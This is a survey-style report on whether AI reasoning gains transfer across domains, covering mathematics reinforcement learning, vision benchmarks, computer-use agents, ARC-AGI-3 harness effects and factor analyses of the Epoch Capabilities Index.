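| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
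| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Qwen's and Gemma's scores changed in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved at planning and science and got worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. This pattern would not occur if mathematics training raised a single ability.

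The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the changes are under one percentage point and could easily be chance. Gemma also improved little in mathematics, gaining 2.5 points on AIME 2024 compared with almost 19 for Qwen, so there was less improvement that could transfer to other domains. Only one of the models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the difference may come from their earlier training rather than the model family.

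For Qwen, the study nearly repeats Huan and colleagues' experiment, but the results are quite different. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps instead of 140 but reached only 33.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7% for Huan and colleagues. The score on GPQA-Diamond rose by 5 points instead of 15. Scores on IFEval and HaluEval each fell by about 7 points, whereas Huan and colleagues had found small rises. Evidently, details of training and testing that both teams might have considered minor have large effects.

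Both teams found that fine-tuning causes more losses than reinforcement learning. In Cheng and colleagues' study, fine-tuned Qwen fell on 10 of the 14 other tests, with its IFEval score dropping from 66.2% to 22.0%, and fine-tuned Gemma fell on all 14. But fine-tuned Qwen scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning, a benefit that Huan and colleagues did not see. The claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning has held up, but not the claim that it preserves general abilities. Reinforcement learning also made Qwen less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

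Two of Qwen's errors show how different the losses can be. When asked to look up facts about axolotls with a software tool, the base model made one correct call. The trained model made the same call but then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the marking program rejected the response for another formatting failure. The other task was to check the claim that the magazine *First for Women* began before *Arthur's Magazine*, using background text that dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. The trained model gave its verdict in the right form but accepted the false claim, which the base model had rejected.

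### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by dividing an answer into two stages. The model first selects a strategy, such as algebra or a search through every case, and then carries it out. In their account, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to select strategies that solved the training problems when a new problem looks similar. It also makes the model less likely to select other strategies, even if the new problem needs them.

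Suppose that, on a new puzzle, a base model uses algebra 40% of the time, checks every case 10% of the time and gives a short direct answer 50% of the time. Mathematics training has rewarded algebra and case-checking equally. If training continues to its limit, only these two strategies survive, and they keep their ratio of four to one. The model then uses algebra 80% of the time and case-checking 20% of the time. If it always carries out its strategy correctly, its chance of success is

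(base chance of surviving strategies that work) / (base chance of all surviving strategies).

For a puzzle that needs case-checking, success rises from 10% to 20% (0.10 / 0.50). For a task that needs a short direct answer, it falls from 50% to zero. The training changes both scores without teaching the model anything new. A real training run stops earlier, so unrewarded strategies would become rarer but not disappear.

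Fine-tuning is riskier on this account because it strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used algebra, the model would also lose case-checking. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost more than Qwen because the teacher was a Qwen model, whose strategies were probably closer to those the smaller Qwen model already tended to use.

They looked for signs of this selection in Qwen's answers to 240 questions from six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Each version of the model answered every question 16 times, and another language model grouped the answers by "route", the main idea behind the solution. The average number of distinct routes per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 after reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval for the fall, 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, the base model split its 16 answers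 among three methods, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times.

About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model might still use some of these methods, but too rarely to appear in 16 answers. If it used a method 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that none of the 16 answers used it.

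The count of routes supports the idea that training narrows the model's choice of methods. It is weaker evidence that this narrowing caused the losses elsewhere, because the six benchmarks did not include tool use or instruction following, where Qwen got worse. The theory can also explain either a gain or a loss on any test, depending on which strategies the test needs. Nobody knows those strategies in advance, so the theory is currently more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

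### Rare successes on BoxNet

Mathematics training may give a model new abilities or make existing ones more reliable. One way to tell which is to give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and count the problems each solves at least once. If the base model solves as many as the trained model when given enough attempts, it probably already had the ability.

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training raised its success rate with one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. It also raised the share of problems Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so it extended the range of puzzles the model could solve within that limit.

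A model could appear to gain a new ability without learning a new strategy. If its chance of solving a puzzle is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, it has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Raising the chance per attempt to 1 in 1,000 increases this to about 64%. An evaluator who saw no successes before training and several afterwards might report a new ability, even though training had only made an existing behaviour more frequent.

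On BoxNet, Gemma's success rate with one attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once rose from 16% to 30%. It became less reliable on puzzles it could already solve and began to solve others.

On AIME 2024 the pattern was reversed. Qwen's success rate with one attempt doubled, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 27 of 30 to 25. The base model had solved one of the two problems behind this drop three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, so the drop could well be chance.

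### Training on several fields at once

Developers of leading models do not train on mathematics alone. Cheng and colleagues came slightly closer to this practice by adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics set and training Qwen again. This model scored higher than the mathematics-only version on all four mathematics tests and on 11 of the 14 others. AIME 2024 rose from 33.1% to 46.2%, CodeContests from 23.6% to 30.2% and ACPBench from 66.1% to 72.1%. Programming practice seems to have helped with mathematics and planning, as one would expect if they depend on a shared ability. Scores for tool use and instruction following fell slightly further.

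Huan and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner, a model trained on a broader mix of subjects. It started from the same Qwen base model and was trained by reinforcement learning on about 232,000 examples that included mathematics, chemistry and business. It scored 44.0% on the healthcare exams and 75.0% on ACPBench, compared with 40.2% and 65.4% for the mathematics-only model. But it scored only 24.4% on AIME 2024, where the mathematics-only model scored 55.7%, and it did no better on graduate-level science. Other researchers had trained General-Reasoner with their own settings, so the choice of subjects is only one possible cause of these differences.

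The reward rule used in mathematics training can also affect performance in other subjects. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with and without an extra reward for correct solutions that resembled an expert's. With the extra reward, the model scored 30.9% rather than 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond, and 50.6% rather than 48.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of many subjects. Both versions were trained on mathematics, so the figures do not measure how much mathematics training helped overall.

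Progress outside mathematics is also harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores from the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

### From 14 billion parameters to frontier models

These experiments show what mathematics training can do, but they cannot show how large the effect is in frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because frontier developers use far more computing power and many more kinds of problems.

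Some of the losses may be smaller in larger models. In their audit, Huan and colleagues compared 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of two fine-tuned models, S1.1 and OpenThinker2. The index for non-reasoning tasks was −166% for the smaller S1.1 and −37% for the larger, and −35% for the smaller OpenThinker2 and −25% for the larger. Developers can also protect other abilities by including them in the training, so a commercial model need not show the losses seen after training on mathematics alone.

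Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B, which comes from the same base model as Huan and colleagues' mathematics-only version, gives a rough idea of how much a full training programme adds. With its reasoning mode on, it scored 79.0% on AIME 2024, 65.0% on GPQA-Diamond and 81.0% on LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone produced about two thirds of the finished model's gain over the base model on AIME 2024 and on GPQA-Diamond, but only about a fifth on LiveCodeBench. Alibaba's training was also much more extensive, so a longer run on mathematics might have closed some of the gap in programming.

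If a frontier model improves sharply in mathematics, these results make some improvement in science plausible, even if the developer did not train for it. They give much less reason to expect an equally large improvement in programming, and they suggest a real chance that some abilities will get worse. They provide no direct evidence about law, because neither Huan and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested legal ability.

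## Images, video and computer screens

The experiments on mathematics training used only text. Gains in reasoning about text also carry over to images, as the single-ability explanation predicts, but only partly. By early 2026 AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was wrong about half the time.

### How an image becomes tokens

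A language model works with tokens, so a picture has to go through extra stages before the model can use it. In a common design:

1. Software resizes the image and cuts it into small squares called patches.
2. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it.
3. A projection module converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words, sometimes merging neighbouring patches to save computing power.
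4. The language model processes the resulting image tokens together with the words of the question.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that text goes straight to the language model. This means only images can lose information in the first three stages.

Suppose the software shrinks a photo of a clock from 1,344 pixels across to 336. A clock hand that was 3 pixels wide is now less than 1 pixel wide. If each patch is 14 pixels across, the image has 24 × 24 = 576 patches. With a minute hand 120 pixels long, the tip moves

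2π × 120 / 60 ≈ 12.6 pixels

each minute, which is less than the width of a patch. The encoder therefore has to record where the tip lies inside its patch, and the language model has to relate that patch to the ones containing the hour hand and the centre of the dial. Models can learn to do both, and many recent ones keep more detail than this example. But a model that learned mostly from captions such as "a clock on a wall" has had little practice at it.

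### Clocks and eye charts

ClockBench tests models on 180 clock designs with 720 questions. When it appeared in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people read 89.1%, according to The Decoder. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people. Stanford HAI contrasts this clock-reading performance with the olympiad gold medal as an example of jagged intelligence. A later table, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.9%, so the size of the rise is approximate, but the discrepancy is too small to account for it.

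When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes. The models' median errors were between one and three hours, which suggests that they often mixed up the hands or guessed. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found direct signs of guessing. GPT-5 answered "10:10" for more than 20% of real clock photos, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 73%, although few clocks in the test showed that time. Watch advertisements usually show 10:10, so the models had probably learned to associate that time with pictures of clocks.

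Targeted training produces only narrow gains. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study in which Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial images of clocks. The models got better at reading familiar styles of clock, but not at reading clocks in real photos or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

The same kind of model can match experts on questions that look harder. MMMU consists of university-level questions that include diagrams, charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2% on it in February 2026, 0.4 percentage points below the best human expert. Much of the difficulty in MMMU lies in knowledge and reasoning, which models can also learn from text, while almost all the difficulty of reading a clock lies in interpreting the picture.

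Reading an eye chart requires even less reasoning. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell which way each symbol on a chart was facing. In their fast modes, GPT was right 97.0% of the time, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. Through its programming interface, Claude scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a shorter one. A low score on a perception test can therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model's ability to perceive the image.

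### The same problem as text and as a picture

Reading a clock has no exact equivalent in text. To isolate the effect of the image, researchers instead take a written problem and show the model a picture of the same words.

In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, every model did worse when a problem was shown as a picture than when it was given as text. To separate misreading from weaker reasoning about images, the study added a third version, in which the model solves the problem from text it has extracted from the picture. If a model scored 80% on the original text, 78% on the extracted text and 65% on the picture, misreading would account for about 2 points of the loss and reasoning directly from the image for the other 13.

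*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in a question with images. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one image and by about 20 with more. To check whether the longer questions caused the drop, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text-only score, which rules out length as the cause.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to models being much less likely to reason step by step when the question came as an image. A simple training recipe narrowed the gap substantially. The problem resembles the answer-format failures in the mathematics experiments, where a model had an ability but did not apply it. The study also notes that earlier tests relied almost entirely on artificially rendered text, whose fonts and layout may cause some of the errors.

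### Whether better reasoning improves vision

The clearest experiment would train a model to reason using only text data and measure its image scores before and after. The comparisons below are less controlled, because developers may have included images in the reasoning training, but they show how much extra reasoning helps with simple visual tasks.

| Test | Model | Little or no reasoning | Extended reasoning |
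|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| ClockBench | GPT-5 | 32.8% | 11.1% |
| Eye charts | GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Eye charts | Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Eye charts | Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Eye charts | Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

The reasoning versions did much worse on clocks, but they differ from the plain versions in more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen's reasoning versions are separately trained models, and the GPT-5 figures compare the chat model with GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. On eye charts, reasoning greatly helped Grok and Gemini but slightly reduced GPT's score. If the encoder has lost the angle of a clock hand, further reasoning cannot recover it. In one example from *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, GPT-5 reasoned at length about an electrical meter showing 20 amps and answered 26.

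Reasoning seems to help more when the picture is easy to identify and the problem is hard. In *TokenSwap*, reasoning models lost less accuracy than other models when images replaced words, while changing the prompt did not reduce the loss. These results are consistent with a shared reasoning ability that depends on a separate ability to see. If so, a large gain in text reasoning suggests that a model will also answer questions about diagrams better, but it is only weak evidence that the model will read a dial better.

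### Video

Video-MMMU tests whether models can learn from 300 educational videos averaging about eight minutes. In Stanford HAI's figures, the best model scored 66.0% and people scored 74.4%. Human experts scored 33.1 points higher on new problems after watching the videos. GPT-4o gained 15.6 points, the most of any model, and about a third of models did worse after watching. Most models on the benchmark's leaderboard are small or date from 2024, so it is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

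Models that generate video provide some evidence of broad gains. Google DeepMind tested its own Veo 3 model on visual tasks it had not been specifically trained for, including solving mazes and simulating how objects float. Veo 3 did better than Veo 2 on all the measured tasks, but outsiders cannot check what the training videos contained.

### Operating a computer

A computer-use agent receives screenshots and responds with clicks and typing. OSWorld tests these agents on desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. The best score on its first version rose from about 12% to 66.3% by early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5% on a checked version.

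XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) then built *OSWorld 2.0*, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a guide, collecting receipts from email and a bank account, and finding the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the agent must pass all of them to complete the task. The table shows the three best models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

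| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. The two models completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

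The agents usually handled individual clicks and commands well, but they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user and failed to check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and fixing mistakes. These problems mattered more than poor visual perception, so better perception alone would not have made the agents reliable.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. This score is not comparable with June's completion rate of 20.6%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 72.6% is an average of partial credit on only the tasks that work without internet access, in an August version of the benchmark. The closest June figure is Claude Opus 4.8's partial credit of 54.8%, but that covers all 108 tasks in an earlier version. OpenAI did not give Astra's completion rate.

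Comparisons within OpenAI's table are more reliable. Astra scored about 7 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded screen, OpenAI's score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. That cut errors by about two thirds, while missed credit on the long tasks fell by only a fifth.

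The tools around the model also change the result. In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could take one action per turn and 18.2% when it could take several. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets agents run text commands as well as click, so its results are not directly comparable with those of agents that only use the screen.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is the second version in a series of grid puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the unpublished puzzles of the first version, and each puzzle in the second was solved by at least two members of the public. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second, leaving little room for higher scores.

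The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the series, tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Models are scored against that baseline, so a model that completes a level but takes more actions than the baseline gets less than full marks.

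The best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026. Under six months later, Astra scored 62.7%.

| Model | Time of test | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release | March 2026 | ARC Prize's general one | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | ARC Prize's general one | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | ARC Prize's general one | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ARC Prize's general one | 62.7% |
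| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from the same model on the same day. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the general harness, Standard, lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

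OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced one sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

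The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra led Sol by 55 points rather than 92.

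Astra's lower score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and its higher score is useful because it is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own tools would get. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, acknowledges that provider-specific settings may make comparisons less fair but considers the settings acceptable if testers report them and the cost.

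The cause of the jump is also unclear. When Claude Opus 5 roughly quadrupled the record in July, Anthropic did not explain the gain, though The Decoder considered targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons. The model receives each frame of the games as a text description, so the result is not evidence of better visual perception. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to solve the games.

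### Learning a board game from experience

The ARC-AGI-3 games are short, whereas Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model can get better at one long, complex game, Earthborne Rangers, by playing it repeatedly and taking notes. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and it consists mostly of text on cards, so weak vision should not hold them back. The part used in the test takes a person two to four hours and has 21 objectives.

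In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported no improvement over 30 playthroughs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three scored far below an expert, who achieved 20 objectives. The models rarely tried new combinations of cards and managed fatigue, the game's main hazard, badly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A strategy guide helped the models achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although Epoch AI later found that a more detailed guide helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had seen in training.

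That finding held for about two months. GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises the researcher's reports. The strategy was legitimate, and the best human player had used the same card, but it let players avoid much of what the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI has since banned the card, according to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The same page reports that frontier models now score above the median human player on average, though only 13 people completed the human trial.

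Epoch AI compares a model's score after eight practice playthroughs with its score without practice, because a high score alone may mean only that the model started out better. In both cases it counts the better of two scored playthroughs, so extra attempts cannot inflate the difference. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with practice in one setting, and other frontier models achieved 2 to 3 more. The models Epoch AI had tested by the end of July showed no gain or did worse. Outside auditors argued that month that the test's arrangements for notes and memory held models back, so the true gains from practice may be larger.

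## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the search for a general factor

Comparing a model's score in one field with its general level helps show whether a jump is broad or narrow. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates that general level. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines results from 41 benchmarks and can compare models released years apart, even after individual benchmarks are saturated.

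If one number per model predicts scores in mathematics, programming and science fairly well, models may have one underlying ability. Psychologists developed factor analysis to examine the same idea about human intelligence. Researchers who apply it to language models regularly find one large factor, but a single ability is only one of several possible causes.

### How overlapping results produce one scale

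The index uses Ho and colleagues' formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), in which C is a model's ability and D and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. It originally did this by minimising the squared errors. According to its *Methodology*, it now uses a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate.

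The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and insensitive elsewhere. A benchmark whose questions range widely in difficulty covers more models but measures each less precisely.

Few models have been tested on all 41 benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses models tested on several of them to link the benchmarks to one another. In the invented example below, the oldest and newest models have no benchmark in common, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.2.

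| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 88% | 50% | no result |
| Middle | no result | 88% | 50% |
| Newest | no result | no result | 88% |

With this slope, a model that scores 88% is 10 points above the test's difficulty, and a model that scores 50% is level with it. Test 2 therefore puts the middle model 10 points above the oldest, and Test 3 puts the newest 10 points above the middle one. So the newest model is 20 points above the oldest, although the two never took the same test.

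Real results fit the curve less closely. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an index of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an index of 142.0 and scored 19%. A curve through those two results gives FrontierMath a slope of about 0.31 and a difficulty of about 147. It predicts about 75% for GPT-5, which has an index of 150, but GPT-5 scored 25%. Epoch AI therefore needs many results, and it publishes a general index only for models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

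The formula determines only relative positions. The predicted scores would stay the same if 100 were added to every ability and difficulty, or if every ability and difficulty were doubled and every slope halved. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. A model with an index of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130. The scale has no maximum.

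All ECI scores have a margin of error except those of the two fixed models. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts GPT-4 at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude 3 Opus at 126.5. These scores are too close to show which of the two models is better, but Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, is clearly ahead of both.

Difficulty here means difficulty for AI models, not for people. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

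The formula gives each model one ability by design, so the index itself is not evidence that models have only one. That has to be judged by how well the predictions match the scores and how closely scores on different benchmarks agree.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured this agreement with rank correlations, which compare the order in which two benchmarks place the same models. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

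These figures bear on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. By Kearns's standard, a mathematics benchmark should agree more closely with other mathematics benchmarks than with tests of other abilities. Epoch AI's benchmarks meet this standard on average, but only narrowly. Models' ranks on one mathematics benchmark predict their ranks in programming almost as well as they predict their ranks on another mathematics benchmark.

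The figures are rough. Some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common, and Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the benchmarks and the ECI, but this is partly circular because the index is built from the same benchmarks.

### Factor analysis on invented scores

Factor analysis asks how few numbers per model would be enough to reproduce a table of scores. The scores below are invented.

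| Model | Programming | Computer use | Mathematics | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 34 | 26 | 24 | 30 |
| B | 33 | 37 | 43 | 47 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 57 | 53 | 67 | 63 | 60 |
| E | 74 | 76 | 64 | 66 | 70 |

The mean score on every test is 50. Squaring each score's distance from 50 and adding up the 20 results gives 4,440, which measures the variation between models. If every model had scored its own average on all four tests, the total would have been 4,000. The models' averages therefore account for 4,000 / 4,440, or 90%, of the variation.

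The remaining variation also has a pattern. Relative to their averages, Models A and E do better in programming and computer use and worse in mathematics and vision, while Models B and D do the opposite. A second number for each model, which measures this contrast, accounts for a further 9% of the variation.

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds such numbers automatically. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. Here the first component gives all four tests equal weight, so it is equivalent to their average. Factor analysis also separates out the part of each score that is specific to that test, including luck.

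Five models would be far too few for a real study, because even random numbers in such a small table would produce a sizeable first component. Researchers guard against this with parallel analysis, in which they run the same calculation on random data of the same shape and keep only the components clearly larger than those from the random data.

The size of the first component follows closely from the correlations. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, its share of the variation is

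share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.73, the first component explains about 75% of the variance. High correlations and a large first component therefore describe the same pattern and should not count as separate evidence.

### One large factor in real scores

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index, using benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights. Many models lacked some scores. Burnham estimated these from the five most similar models, which could have made models look more alike than they are.

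*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) is the largest of these studies in which researchers tried to remove near-duplicates. They started with 3,862 open models from a public repository and removed those that were too similar, leaving 591. Across 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73 and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. In people, the corresponding figures are usually 0.45 to 0.50 and 40% to 50%.

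This does not mean that language models are more general than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were long and models do not get tired, so luck affected the scores less than it affects human scores. The tests were also narrow. None measured spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from one collection of multiple-choice questions, MMLU.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and parallel analysis did not support a second factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor accounted for 90%, but the main analysis covered only 19 models and five benchmarks.

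| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Burnham | at least 8 scores each | up to 39 | about 50% |

The share falls as the number of benchmarks rises. The formula above suggests that the number alone has little effect, since with a correlation of 0.73, going from 5 benchmarks to 39 would lower the share only from 78% to 74%. A more likely reason is that larger collections contain more varied tests. Burnham's included video, computer use and a factory-building game, while Krakauer's five covered knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The studies also used different statistical methods, so their results are only roughly comparable.

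### Evidence for more than one dimension

Burnham's second component resembled the contrast in the invented table. Tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), had positive weights. VideoMME, a video test (−0.35), VPCT, a picture-reasoning test (−0.28), and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26) had negative weights. Burnham first described the component as the profile of a model that is good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

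The five models with the most Claudiness were all Claude models, and the five with the least were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant under parallel analysis, but noise would be unlikely to separate two companies so cleanly, and the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic programming. Burnham took the pattern as a sign that skill in one field does not fully carry over to others, since Claude models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment in it.

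Ilić and Gignac also found that a model with only a general factor fitted their data poorly. The model they accepted added a smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures by how well they predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of open models. Each structure's score was the chance that it gave a higher probability of a correct answer to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A single general factor scored 0.90. Adding a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks raised this to 0.95.

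A structure with six unrelated factors and no general one also scored 0.95, so a model's other answers on a benchmark are evidently enough to predict its next one. But this structure assumes that scores on different benchmarks are unrelated, so it matched the actual correlations less well than the structures with a general factor. The results favour a general factor combined with abilities or habits specific to each benchmark.

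Adding people to the data also requires more dimensions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so this extension of the ECI uses four skill axes.

### What a domain-specific index can show

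For its mathematics and software engineering indices, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' abilities. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in the domain to get a score. The cyber index also uses extra benchmarks and a separate fit.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) applied this method to Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general index implied, and Claude models generally did worse in mathematics. One such gap could be chance, but a gap that recurs over several generations is harder to reconcile with a single ability. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index. Anthropic may have trained these models more in mathematics,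 or a general improvement may have reduced the gap, but the index cannot distinguish between these causes.

It also cannot show which domain has grown fastest over the long run. Suppose that over two years the best model's general index rises from 130 to 150, while its log-odds rise by 6 on a mathematics test and by 2 on a law test. In the general formula, both gains must come from the same 20-point rise in ability, so the slope is 6 / 20 = 0.3 for the mathematics test and 2 / 20 = 0.1 for the law test.

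A mathematics index then converts the gain of 6 back into 6 / 0.3 = 20 points, and a law index converts the gain of 2 into 2 / 0.1 = 20 points. Dividing by the slope removes the faster growth in mathematics, so both domains appear to have improved at the same rate.

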